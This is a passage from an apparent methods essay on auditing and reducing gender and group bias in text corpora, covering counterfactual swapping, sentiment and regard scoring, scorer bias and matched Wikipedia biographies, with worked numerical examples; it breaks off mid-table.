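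Coverage also depends on the kind of text. Tokpo and Calders trained a classifier to guess the gender in a text and ran it on the swapped texts. By this measure, the dictionary method with names had changed the gender in 98.6% of the biographies, but only 79% of online comments and 75% of court cases. These estimates are rough, since the figure for court cases was already 36% before any swapping.

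### How much partial swapping removes

Suppose a corpus has *n* mentions of women with an average sentiment of *w*, and *n* mentions of men with an average of *m*. A curator picks a random share *c* of each group's mentions, swaps them and adds the copies. The women's average becomes (*w* + *cm*)/(1 + *c*) and the men's becomes (*m* + *cw*)/(1 + *c*). Subtracting one from the other gives

remaining gap = original gap × (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*).

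If the swapped mentions replace the originals, the women's average is (1 − *c*)*w* + *cm* and the men's is (1 − *c*)*m* + *cw*, so the original gap between them is multiplied by 1 − 2*c*.

| Share swapped | Gap left if copies are added | Gap left if originals are replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 80% |
| 16% | 72% | 68% |
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 80% | 11% | −60% |
| 100% | 0% | −100% |

A negative figure means the gap has reversed. Replacing every mention just exchanges the two groups, so the coin flip uses a probability of one half. With added copies, a curator has to swap a third of all mentions to halve the gap, and 16% coverage shrinks a gap of 0.15 only to about 0.11.

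The formula assumes that the groups are the same size, that swapping doesn't change a mention's score, and that the swapped mentions are a random sample. Group size matters little here. At 16% coverage, 72% of the gap remains when the groups are the same size, and 68% remains when there are twice as many men as women.

Randomness matters much more, because the mentions that a program can't swap often differ from the ones it can. Suppose half the mentions are of named people and show a gap of 0.30, while the other half are of unnamed people and show none. The overall gap is 0.15. A curator swaps all the unnamed mentions and adds the copies, so *c* is 50% and the formula predicts a remaining gap of 0.05. The actual gap is 0.10, because the added copies dilute the mentions that caused the gap but don't change them. If the curator also duplicates the named mentions unchanged, as in the example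 about Tom, the gap stays at 0.15.

Some pipelines swap in one direction only. Görge and colleagues replace words for the larger group with words for the smaller one, and their more careful version aims for just enough swaps to even out the counts. With 2,000 mentions of men and 1,000 of women, that means turning 500 mentions of men into mentions of women. The women's average rises from −0.05 to 0, entirely because of the added sentences, which were originally written about men. The men's average should stay at +0.10, so the gap falls from 0.15 to 0.10. This is better than dropping 1,000 mentions of men, which leaves the gap at 0.15.

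### Letting a language model repair the copies

Newer versions of CDA use language models to fix awkward swaps. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) swap the words first and then have a version of Llama 3 rephrase each sentence with more context. They also discard the 30% of sentences whose meaning is most uncertain, as estimated using the smaller model they want to debias.

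Rephrasing the CDA text largely solves the problem of clumsy text. On one measure, BERT, an old and small language model, preferred a meaningful continuation to a meaningless one 79.9% of the time before debiasing, 68.4% after training on plain CDA text and 78.7% after training on the rephrased text. On a stereotype test where 50 means no preference, BERT's score went from 60.0 to 58.6 with plain CDA and 57.8 with the rephrased text. Compared with plain CDA, rephrasing therefore improved fluency much more than fairness.

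Rephrasing swapped sentences can reintroduce a sentiment gap. Complete swapping removes the gap because the two versions of a sentence differ only in the listed words, but a language model that rewrites one version may add warmth for one gender and achievements for the other. Rickman's case notes show that some models write differently about otherwise identical men and women. Parihar and colleagues test for stereotypes, fluency and performance on various tasks, but not for equal tone in the rewritten sentences. Filtering also lowers coverage. If a curator used two-sided CDA and discarded a random 30% of the copies, about 18% of the original gap would remain.

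A language model used to swap gender may also leave some names unchanged. Tokpo and Calders found that ChatGPT sometimes did this, especially with the names of public figures. Skipping these names helps keep the text factual, but it leaves some of the most frequently mentioned people with their original gender.

### Deleting names and pronouns

A curator can delete identity words instead of swapping them, in the hope that a reader or a model that can't tell a person's gender can't treat them differently because of it.

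In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) tested this on 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed the first sentence of each biography, which names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. In one condition they also deleted the person's first name and eleven words: he, she, her, his, him, hers, himself, herself, mr, mrs and ms.

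They then measured the recoverability of gender, meaning how well a classifier could still infer it from text stripped of its obvious markers. So that the classifier couldn't just guess gender from occupation, they trained it on 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations and balanced the test data the same way, which made chance accuracy 50%. A simple model that uses only which words occur reached 65.5%, and a neural network reached 68.2%.

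Gaps in the deletion list explain part of this result. The words that helped the network most were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", all overt markers that the list had left out. A longer list would have removed them and probably lowered the accuracy, but it might not have lowered it to 50%, because many other words correlate with gender to some degree. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that deleting all such words isn't feasible. They suggest that women and men may present themselves differently or specialise in different things within an occupation.

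Deleting names and pronouns made the occupation classifiers fairer, with almost no loss of accuracy. Before deletion, the simplest classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Across occupations, the classifiers recognised women less often than men where women were a minority, and the correlation between women's share of an occupation and the gap in recognition was 0.82 to 0.86, depending on the model. After deletion, the gaps were smaller, but the correlation was still 0.71 to 0.74.

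Swapping has had mixed results on the same biographies. *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models* (Zhu, Stureborg and Fain, 2023) found that CDA reduced the typical gap in recognition only from 15.7 to 14.2 points, and widened the gap in 39% of the professions. Tokpo and Calders, who also swapped names, saw the gap fall from 13.3 to 5.5 points, but they had grouped the professions into two classes and deliberately unbalanced the training data, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

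Deleting gendered words leaves any correlation between gender and the remaining words intact. "Her team adores her" becomes "team adores", and if adoring teams appear mostly in the corpus's texts about women, the phrase still predicts that the text is about a woman. Swapping with complete two-sided CDA makes the phrase occur equally often with both genders, so a classifier without access to the swapped words can't use it to predict gender better than chance.

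### Gender in "debiased" word vectors

The best-known demonstration that a classifier can recover removed information concerns word vectors, not texts. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed removing gender from these vectors by finding the direction that separates words like "he" from words like "she" and setting every gender-neutral word's position along it to zero. "Nurse" is then no closer to "she" than to "he".

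Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 1,000 words that leaned most strongly towards one gender before this treatment and used an algorithm to sort their treated vectors into two clusters. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most strongly leaning words and tested it on the other 4,000. They repeated both tests on vectors from GN-GloVe, a method that collects gender information in one coordinate during training so that users can drop it.

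| Accuracy in recovering the original leaning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, Bolukbasi's method | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Clustering, GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier, Bolukbasi's method | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Classifier, GN-GloVe | 98.7% | 96.5% |

The treatment changes how words relate to "he" and "she" but barely changes how the words relate to each other. "Nurse" is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which is enough for a classifier to recover its gender association. These accuracies apply only to the most strongly gendered words and would presumably be lower for an average word.

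Both methods alter the vectors or their training, and neither alters the corpus. Hall Maudslay and colleagues ran similar tests on vectors that they had trained on swapped text. With name swapping and the coin flip, the words separated much less cleanly by gender: a measure of cluster purity fell by 58% for news and 39% for Wikipedia. Even so, a classifier still recovered a word's original leaning 88.9% of the time on Wikipedia. (It is a coincidence that this matches Gonen and Goldberg's figure.)

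A curator probably should not want this number to reach 50%. "Engineer" and "car" may both lean male, but as Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out, they also occur together for reasons unrelated to gender. A classifier that has learned that "engineer" leans male can predict the same for "car" from their similarity alone. To prevent this, a curator would have to remove the topical association between the words as well as the stereotype.

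### Removing sentiment itself

A more direct way to deal with differences in tone is to remove the tone. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, tried this with 2,000 Amazon reviews, about half of them positive. They asked two language models, GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral 7B, to rewrite each review so that nobody could tell whether it was positive, while keeping everything else. In the most effective version, the model first listed the parts that expressed sentiment and then rewrote the review without them. Three people did the same with 152 of the reviews.

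For each set of rewritten reviews, they trained a new classifier to recover the original sentiment. They trained another to identify the product category, to check that other information had survived.

| Reviews | Sentiment recovered | Category recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.5% | 94.6% |
| Mistral 7B, two steps | 84.1% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4, one step | 82.4% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4, two steps | 75.7% | 94.5% |
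| Human editors, two steps | 80.0% | 84.2% |
| Projection of the vectors | 52.4% | 94.6% |

GPT-4 removed about a third of the classifier's advantage over chance. Human editors appear to have removed a similar share, but the margin of error is 14.5 points either way, so they may have removed none. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues take the human result as a sign that sentiment and content may not be fully separable in such texts. That is plausible whatever the exact figure, because a sentence like "The battery lasted two days" contains no emotional word, but readers can still guess the reviewer's star rating. GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones may well do better, but even a perfect editor could not keep that sentence's content and also hide the reviewer's opinion.

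The projection in the last row removes the sentiment direction from the vectors that represent the reviews, rather than editing the text, much as Bolukbasi's method removes gender from word vectors. It does well partly because the classifier looks for a straight-line boundary between positive and negative reviews, which is the kind of difference projection removes. A more flexible classifier might recover more, as one did with gender in Gonen and Goldberg's experiment. Projection is also of limited use to a curator who has to publish a corpus, because the treated vectors may not correspond to any text a person could write.

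Most curators also do not need to remove all sentiment. A newspaper may criticise ministers as long as it criticises women and men equally for the same conduct, so rewriting can aim for the same tone towards both rather than a neutral one.

### What recoverability proves

If a classifier beats chance on new examples, the information is still in the text. For example, biographies edited to remove gender still contain traces of it if a classifier can identify the women 68% of the time.

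If a classifier can still infer gender after identity words are swapped or deleted, that doesn't necessarily mean the remaining information is unfair. A biography may mention a women's football team because its subject played for one. A classifier can use that to infer her gender, but the mention doesn't make the description of her any colder, and deleting it would remove part of her career from the biography.

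A classifier's ability to recover gender from edited text does not prove that a model trained for another purpose will use that information to anyone's disadvantage. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their neural network gave some weight to the word "women" even for occupations it predicted about equally well for women and men. To find out whether a model uses a feature, a tester has to change the feature and see whether the output changes. Swapping the pronouns and other gender words, with first names removed, changed the predicted occupation for 4.6% to 12.2% of the biographies, depending on the model. *EQUITRIAGE* changes the gender words and the name separately, which shows which of them affects the model's decision.

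The accuracy of the best possible classifier limits how much two groups of texts can differ in average sentiment. If the groups are equally large and this accuracy is *A*, making one group's texts match the other's would require replacing a share 2*A* − 1 of them. On a scale from −1 to +1, each replacement changes a score by at most 2, so the sentiment gap can't exceed 2(2*A* − 1). If *A* is 50%, the groups don't differ in sentiment or in anything else that can be measured from the texts.

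Real classifiers don't give an auditor that assurance, because their accuracy is only a lower limit for *A*, and a better classifier might find more. Even if 52% were the true maximum, the bound would still allow a gap of 0.08. Urchs and colleagues reported a gap of about 0.01 for *taz* in 2023, which could exist even if the best possible classifier were right only 50.3% of the time. To find a gap that small, an auditor has to measure sentiment directly.

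## Measuring sentiment and framing toward people

To measure how a corpus treats two groups, an auditor has to turn a large number of sentences into one score for each group. This usually takes five steps:

1. Find the people mentioned in each text.
2. Link each person's names, titles and pronouns.
3. Assign each person to a group, or to "unknown".
4. Score the text about each person.
5. Average the scores for each group and compare them.

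Step 4 needs the most explanation, but a mistake at any step can create a gap or hide one.

### Finding, linking and labelling people

Searching for keywords is the simplest way to find text about a group, but it also returns irrelevant text, such as chess games that mention "black" and software updates that mention "disabled". In *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026) collected 527 million Reddit posts about groups such as gay and straight, Black and White, or old and young people. To filter out irrelevant posts, they added a language filter, a relevance classifier for each pair of groups, and patterns that catch phrases like "Walter White". Two people then checked 700 of the remaining comments. Both considered 3.3% of them irrelevant, and at least one considered 6.1% irrelevant.

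A language model can look for people without a word list, but the result depends on the prompt. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) describes a pipeline for studying media bias in which changing the prompt lowered the share of articles with a labelled person from 8.25% to 5.77%. Human readers also sometimes disagree about whom a text is about. In *Who Is the Story About?* (2025), annotators picked out the main organisations in 50 news articles, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.35 and 0.64, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

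Pronouns can also be linked to the wrong person. In "Brandt told her deputy that she was brilliant", the praise could be about either woman. Such an error affects a comparison of women and men only when it confuses a woman with a man, because text about one group is then counted under the other.

Wrong group labels also shrink the measured gap. If the groups are equally large and a random share *e* of each has the wrong label, the measured gap is the true gap times 1 − 2*e*. The same formula applies to swapping mentions in place, because a mislabelled woman counts as a man. With 10% of labels wrong, a gap of 0.15 is measured as 0.12.

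Deleting names and pronouns makes gender harder to infer, so an audit of the cleaned corpus can understate gender gaps in sentiment and framing. If the share of wrong gender labels rises from 5% to 20%, the measured gap falls from 90% of the true gap to 60%, even though the sentiment and framing haven't changed. To avoid this, an auditor can label people in the original corpus and carry the labels over to the cleaned version.

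When the evidence is weak, an "unknown" label is better than a guess. In estimating where Reddit users live, Hemmatian and colleagues record only the country if the evidence for a particular US state is weak, and "unknown" if the evidence for the country is weak too. The people left out may differ from the rest, however, so an auditor should report how many there are and how the text about them scores.

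The last step is to average the sentiment scores, either over mentions or over people. Suppose a corpus mentions one female minister 900 times, with an average sentiment of −0.2, and 100 other women once each, with an average of +0.1. The average over mentions is −0.17, but the average over women is +0.10. The first is closer to what a model would train on, and the second is closer to how the corpus treats a typical woman, so it makes sense to report both. To estimate the margin of error, an auditor should resample people rather than sentences, because 900 sentences about one minister aren't 900 independent observations.

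### Whose sentiment, and toward whom

The oldest kind of sentiment score rates a whole document, and people can assign these scores fairly consistently. In *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (2026), three raters scored each of 588 newspaper articles, and their ratings agreed closely enough to serve as a benchmark. But a document may score low only because it reports grim events.

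Target-level sentiment is the tone toward one person or group. To measure it, a scorer receives a passage with the target marked and has to ignore the tone toward everything else. In *Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs*, Dobranić, Munda and colleagues (2026) put tags around each mention of a nationality or region and gave the model the sentence containing the mention, the two sentences before it and the two after it.

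Even a good target-level score can miss something, because a sentence can lower a reader's opinion of someone without any emotional language. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, ran two popular sentiment tools on a sentence about someone who had worked as a pimp for 15 years, and both rated it neutral. They proposed measuring *regard* instead, meaning how a text causes readers to perceive the group it mentions. Two of their examples, with "XYZ" standing for a member of any group, show how regard and sentiment can point in opposite directions:

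| Sentence | Sentiment | Regard for XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy." | Positive | Negative |
| "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone." | Negative | Positive |

Sheng and colleagues had three people label each of 360 sentences written by language models for sentiment and regard, with the group's name replaced by "XYZ". The sentiment and regard labels had a correlation of 0.95 in sentences about a person's reputation and 0.70 in sentences about occupations. Scores from VADER, a widely used sentiment tool, correlated with the human regard labels at only 0.69 for reputation and 0.54 for occupations. A sentiment tool is therefore a poor way to measure regard in texts about people's work, which include most professional biographies and much news.

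Sheng and colleagues also trained a classifier to score regard, using just 212 sentences. It was right about 79% of the time, but they tested it on only 30 sentences, so the margin of error is roughly 15 points either way. Researchers still use regard classifiers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), for example, scores a model's text and then subtracts the score of a Wikipedia reference text, so that a grim historical subject doesn't count against the model.

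### When regard scores come out level

The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied several measures to RedditBias, a dataset of about 11,800 Reddit comments collected by searching for group names next to negative attributes, as in "gays are mentally ill". Text about sexual minorities scored 0.054 lower in sentiment than text about the majority, and up to 0.125 higher in toxicity. Regard scores differed by at most 0.02 between groups.

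The texts may not differ in regard, even though they are a collection of insults. RedditBias lets users replace "gay" with "straight" in the same insult. If the majority-group texts were made this way, they are just as insulting as the originals, and the sentiment and toxicity scores are wrong.

The other reading is that the regard classifier isn't sensitive to this kind of language. Zhang and colleagues allow for both, but another of their results makes the second more plausible. In a dataset that contrasts stereotyped sentence continuations with others, the stereotyped ones scored higher in toxicity and lower in sentiment, but regard again stayed about the same.

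An auditor can check whether the sentiment classifier detects disrespect by running it on a few hundred comments, from the same source as the audited text, that people have labelled as respectful or disrespectful. If the classifier can't distinguish the two, similar scores across groups are not evidence that the text treats those groups with equal respect.

### Power and agency

Keller and Brandt, the two pharmacists, would probably both score well on regard. Their profiles differ mostly in who does what. Connotation frames are designed to measure that difference by recording what a verb implies about the people it connects.

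Sap, Prasetio and colleagues (2017), in *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films*, asked crowdworkers about the power and agency that verbs imply in bare phrases such as "X rescued Y". *Power* is about who has authority over whom. Someone who implores a tribunal has less power than the tribunal, while someone who makes demands of it has more. *Agency* is about whether the subject is decisive and moves events along. "Determine" implies more agency than "experience", and "wait" implies little. A verb can give agency to one person and power to another. In "She amuses him", an example from *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019), she has high agency, but he has more power.

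To score a corpus, a program finds the subject and object of each verb, looks the verb up in the list, and counts how often each person is on the stronger or weaker side. This method accounts for the verb's meaning, unlike the newspaper study's ratio of subjects to objects.

Sap and colleagues applied their list to 772 film scripts with about 21,000 characters and controlled for how much each character said. When the descriptions of a character contained one standard deviation more high-agency verbs, the odds that the character was a woman were about 61% lower.

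Such a list has several weak points:

- **Agreement.** On Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, the crowdworkers reached only 0.34 for power and 0.27 for agency. They rarely gave opposite answers, though. Most disagreements were between "moderate" and one of the extremes.
- **Coverage.** The list has about 2,000 verbs for agency and 1,700 for power, and a program that relies on it has to skip the rest.
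- **Context.** *Framing War Across Languages* (2026), which examines Wikipedia articles about wars, gives "survived" as a verb that suggests vulnerability. A prime minister who survived a leadership challenge, however, has won it. For *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020), annotators therefore judged verbs in full newspaper sentences, with 300 verbs in three contexts each for English, Spanish and Russian.
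- **Attachment.** *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) describes a sentence in which the method gave gay people high agency because "homosexual" was part of the subject of "violate". The subject was actually homosexual relationships. All the errors that turned up in the sample overstated agency.

### Words that lean toward one group

Measures of sentiment, regard and connotation frames only detect what their designers thought to measure. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can compare the words used about each group and see which ones stand out, though ranking those words is harder than it seems.

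*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compares several ways of ranking words by party in US Senate speeches about abortion. Ranking by difference in frequency made "to" the most Democratic word and "the" the most Republican, because very common words differ by large amounts through chance alone. Ratios favour rare words instead. Republicans' odds of using "baby" and its variants were 5.4 times those of Democrats, which is informative, but their odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high.

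Their solution is to compute a log-odds ratio with a prior and then divide it by its standard error. For a given word, let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be the number of times it occurs in the text about each group, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the total number of words in each text. The prior adds *α* imaginary occurrences of the word to both texts, in proportion to how common the word is in general, and *α*₀ is the sum of these additions over all words. Then

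*δ* = log [(*y*₁ + *α*) / (*n*₁ + *α*₀ − *y*₁ − *α*)] − log [(*y*₂ + *α*) / (*n*₂ + *α*₀ − *y*₂ − *α*)]

and, approximately,

*z* = *δ* / √[1/(*y*₁ + *α*) + 1/(*y*₂ + *α*)].

(The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which is where the method gets its usual name, log-odds with an informative Dirichlet prior.)

An invented example has 100,000 words about women, 100,000 words about men, and a prior equivalent to 10,000 words of average text from the same corpus.

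| Word | About women | About men | *α* | Difference | *δ* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6,100 | 6,000 | 605 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| cheerful | 60 | 20 | 4 | 40 | 0.98 | 4.1 |
| plucky | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 4 | 3.04 | 1.3 |

The top-ranked word is "the" by difference, "plucky" by log-odds ratio, and "cheerful" only by *z*. For "cheerful", *δ* is close to log(64/24) = 0.98 and the standard error is √(1/64 + 1/24) = 0.24. Dividing *δ* by the standard error gives a *z* of 4.1.

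The usual threshold is a *z* of 1.96 in either direction, but about one word in twenty would pass it by chance even if the groups didn't differ, so a list of 10,000 words would contain about 500 false positives. The formula also treats every occurrence as independent. If 30 of the 60 uses of "cheerful" come from one article, the evidence is much weaker than a *z* of 4.1 would normally indicate.

A word with a high *z* also isn't necessarily part of a framing difference. *A Systematic Media Frame Analysis of 1.5 Million New York Times Articles* (2020) used this method to find the words that characterise different frames. For "crime and punishment", the top five were "police", "prosecutors", "charges", "officers" and "arrested". These words describe a subject, so if a newspaper writes about men more often in crime reports, the same words will top the list for men.

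### Language models as annotators

A language model can do any of these scoring tasks from written instructions, without a word list or much training data, but its performance needs checking for each corpus. Dobranić and colleagues tested four fairly small models on Slovene newspapers from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, whose scanned text is full of errors. They compared the models' answers with human labels for 371 mentions of groups such as Germans or Italians.

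The model they chose was right 69.5% of the time. However, 287 of the 371 mentions were neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have been right 77% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide when most text is neutral. The reported error rates make it possible to work out how many mentions the model put in each category:

| | Human labels | Model's labels |
|---|---|---|
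| Positive | 40 | 30 |
| Neutral | 287 | 247 |
| Negative | 44 | 94 |

If a positive mention counts as +1 and a negative one as −1, the average is −0.01 with human labels and −0.17 with the model's labels. This error would cancel out in a comparison between two groups only if it were equally large for both. That is unlikely if one group appears mostly in neutral reports and the other mostly in arguments, because a model that mislabels neutral text as negative has more chances to do so with the first group.

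Larger and newer models would probably do better on this task, but a larger model isn't necessarily fairer. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 sentences. They then asked seven models, in six languages, for the sentiment toward the politician. The answers should not have depended on the name, but they did for every model in every language. On average, the models rated sentences more positively with left-wing and centrist names and more negatively with far-right ones. Larger models were more accurate but also more biased. The models tested are at least about two years old, and the test would be worth repeating on any model an auditor wants to use.

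### Scorers have biases of their own

Ordinary sentiment classifiers have the same problem. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, tested one on the words "I hate" followed by a celebrity's name. On a scale from −1 to +1, it scored the sentence −0.10 for Katy Perry, −0.30 for Justin Timberlake, −0.40 for Taylor Swift and −0.60 for Rihanna. They then took 1,000 real comments from each of four online sources and replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of various controversial people. The highest and lowest scores for the same comment differed by about 0.4 on average.

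A sentiment tool can score a text as negative because of the word it uses for a group. Zhang and colleagues found that VADER scored sentences about poverty much lower than matching sentences about wealth, because its dictionary treats "poor" as a negative word. They describe a similar effect for "elderly" and "disabled". With a tool like this, a corpus will seem negative toward disabled people just because it uses the word "disabled".

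A sentiment classifier's bias can also favour the group that an auditor expects to be worse off. In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) tested classifiers in five languages with pairs such as "The conversation with him was irritating" and the same sentence with "her". They measured bias as the average difference in score between the two versions. Several classifiers, particularly simple ones without pretraining, scored the male version lower. Such a classifier would underestimate a real gap to women's disadvantage.

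### Measuring the scorer's bias and subtracting it

The same kind of swap lets an auditor estimate how much of a gap comes from the scorer. In the running example, text about women averages −0.05 and text about men +0.10, a gap of 0.15. The auditor draws 500 sentences about women and 500 about men from the corpus and makes two versions of each, one with a common man's name and one with a common woman's name, changing the pronouns to match. Suppose the versions with men's names average +0.05 and the versions with women's names +0.01. Since the sentences are otherwise identical, the 0.04 difference comes from the scorer, and the corrected gap is 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11.

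If the scorer had favoured women by 0.04 instead, the corrected gap would be 0.19. Urchs and colleagues reported a gap of only 0.01 for *taz*, which a bias of 0.01 in the German sentiment classifier would be enough to explain entirely.

The subtraction assumes that the scorer's bias is the same in every kind of sentence, which is often false. When Prabhakaran and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier, changing the name affected the scores of mild comments more than those of very toxic ones. Suppose that a scorer marks a neutral sentence down by 0.08 if it contains a woman's name but scores strongly worded sentences correctly, and that 80% of the text about women is neutral but only 20% of the text about men is. Half of the 1,000 test sentences are then neutral, so the swap still gives an average bias of 0.04. But the scorer's error in the text about women averages 0.064, so the true gap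 is 0.086, not the 0.11 that the subtraction gives.

A more careful method is to score all the text twice, first with men's names everywhere and then with women's names everywhere, and calculate the gap each time. The names then can't favour either group within a run. Here the gaps are 0.086 and 0.134. The simple subtraction gives only their midpoint, which hides the uncertainty. If the two runs agree, subtraction is safe in this respect.

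Swapping names is also invalid when a sentence's meaning depends on who is named. As Prabhakaran and colleagues point out, "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get different scores. Elbouanani and colleagues excluded sentences that a new name would make false, such as those with "US President Donald Trump". Ordinary names are therefore safer than famous ones. Elbouanani and colleagues also found that models were more consistent when invented politicians replaced real ones. But the invented names had the same gender as the real ones, so this wouldn't remove a general bias against women's names.

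Finally, the swap detects only bias from the words that change. If a scorer gives lower scores to text containing "nurse" or "elderly", swapping "Laura" for "Martin" won't reveal it. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn that a model can show no bias on their test and still cause harm. A shift of zero means nothing needs to be subtracted for names, but other biases may remain.

### Checking against people and other scorers

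The most direct check is to have people label a sample of the same text. The sample should contain enough mentions of each group to estimate the scorer's error for that group, because a scorer that is 80% accurate overall may be 90% accurate for men and 70% for women. The annotators should not know which group a sentence is about, so Sheng and colleagues hid the names behind "XYZ".

People don't agree perfectly, and their agreement limits how well a scorer can be expected to do. It varies a lot with the task:

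| Task | Agreement between people |
|---|---|
| Regard, three categories (Sheng and colleagues) | kappa 0.67 |
| Sentiment, three categories (Sheng and colleagues) | kappa 0.60 |
| Main organisations in a news article (*Who Is the Story About?*) | kappa 0.35 to 0.64 |
| Power implied by a verb (Sap and colleagues) | alpha 0.34 |
| Agency implied by a verb (Sap and colleagues) | alpha 0.27 |

Kappa depends on how common each answer is. When two people checked 100 comments about age from Hemmatian and colleagues' data for relevance, they agreed on 98, but kappa was 0. Almost every comment was relevant, so two people who said yes each time would have agreed about as often. An auditor should report plain agreement next to kappa.

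Using several sentiment tools helps show how much a result depends on the tool. Hemmatian and colleagues ran three on a sample of 60,551 posts. Stanza, a neural network, rated 64% of the posts negative, compared with 35% for VADER and 20% for TextBlob. The average of the three had a reliability of 0.63, where 1 is perfect. A statement like "64% of posts about this group are negative" therefore means very little without the name of the tool. A difference between groups is more credible if all three tools show it, but the tools are not fully independent. VADER and TextBlob, which both rely on dictionaries, agreed more with each other than with Stanza and may share mistakes, such as treating "disabled" as a negative word.

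Agreement with expectations is even weaker evidence that a sentiment scorer is valid. Hemmatian and colleagues tested validity partly by checking whether posts about marginalised groups scored as more negative than posts about dominant ones. A good scorer should give this result if people on Reddit really are more hostile to marginalised groups, but so would a scorer biased against those groups.

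An auditor can also estimate the gap from human labels alone if the gap is large enough. Suppose scores for single mentions have a standard deviation of 0.3. The auditor then needs about 30 independent mentions per group to keep the margin of error no larger than a gap of 0.15, but about 7,000 for a gap of 0.01.

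## Comparing like with like: separating unequal treatment from unequal subject matter

Even a perfectly measured sentiment gap doesn't prove that writers treat two groups differently, because the groups may appear in different kinds of story. Statisticians call this confounding. A third factor, such as occupation, is related to both group membership and tone, and can create, hide or reverse a gap.

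In the running example, text about women averages −0.05 and text about men +0.10. Suppose everyone in the corpus is either a politician or an athlete:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | −0.15 (750 mentions) | −0.20 (500 mentions) |
| Athletes | +0.25 (250) | +0.20 (1,500) |
| Everyone | −0.05 (1,000) | +0.10 (2,000) |

Among both politicians and athletes, the newspaper's text about women is 0.05 warmer than its text about men. Overall, the text about women is 0.15 colder because three quarters of the mentions of women are of politicians, whom the newspaper criticises, while three quarters of the mentions of men are of athletes, whom it praises. If a curator closed the overall gap by making all text about women 0.15 warmer, it would be 0.20 warmer than the text about men in each occupation.

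The overall gap still matters because, if the newspaper ignores successful sportswomen, the mix of occupations is an editorial choice, which Sobhy calls framing by selection. Holding occupation fixed removes that choice from the comparison, so an auditor should report both the overall gap and the gap within occupations.

### Matching biographies on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has the same problem on a large scale. *Wikigender* (2022), a study of its English biographies, found that men outnumber women in every common field except modelling, where there are five women for each man. In *First Women, Second Sex*, Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Menczer (2015) found that the words most typical of men's biographies were "played", "footballer" and "league". Field, Park and colleagues (2022) point out in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* that these words reflect Wikipedia's larger number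 of male footballers and don't show that editors leave out women's football careers.

Field and colleagues therefore paired each woman's biography with the most similar biography of a man. They used 444,045 English articles about living people, leaving out very short ones, and judged similarity by the categories editors attach to each article. Steve Jobs's article, for example, is in "Pixar people" and "Directors of Apple Inc."

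They tried six ways of choosing the best match. The simplest counts shared categories, but this favours men whose articles have many categories, and those articles tend to be long. Dividing by the number of categories overcorrects and favours articles with few. Either error could create a false difference in article length, which was one of the things they wanted to compare.

The method that worked best, pivot-slope TF-IDF, gives more weight to rare categories, since two people who share "American short story writers" have more in common than two who share "Living people". It also softens the division. Instead of the number of categories *n*, it uses

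(1 − *s*) × 9.3 + *s* × *n*,

where 9.3 is the average number of categories per article and *s* is a setting between 0 and 1, which they tuned to 0.3. An article with 4 categories gets a divisor of 7.7 and an article with 30 gets 15.5. The second article's penalty is thus about twice the first's, where plain division would make it seven and a half times as large. Finally, they dropped pairs with fewer than two categories in common.

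They checked how well the groups matched using the standardised mean difference (SMD), the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. For a category, the average is the share of a group's articles in it. If a category contains 10% of the men's biographies and 5% of the women's, its SMD is 0.05/0.26 = 0.19. There is no agreed cut-off, but researchers often use 0.1 or 0.25, so this category would fail at 0.1 but pass at 0.25.

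The SMD can be small for a rare category even when that category is completely one-sided. If a category contains 0.4% of the women's biographies and none of the men's, its SMD is only 0.09. The average category in this dataset has about 20 articles, far below 0.4%, so an auditor should also check broader groupings, such as all sports together.

Field and colleagues ran a second check on groups where they expected no bias, such as American football players from Pennsylvania. A good method should find comparison articles with similar length, vocabulary and topics. Pivot-slope TF-IDF did this best overall.

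### What changed after matching

The effect of matching is clearest in their results on race. They compared three groups of Americans with "unmarked" Americans, whose articles don't label them as members of a racial minority. The figures are average article lengths in words.

| | Before matching: group | Before matching: unmarked | After matching: group | After matching: unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
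| African American | 902 | 711 | 943 | 959 |
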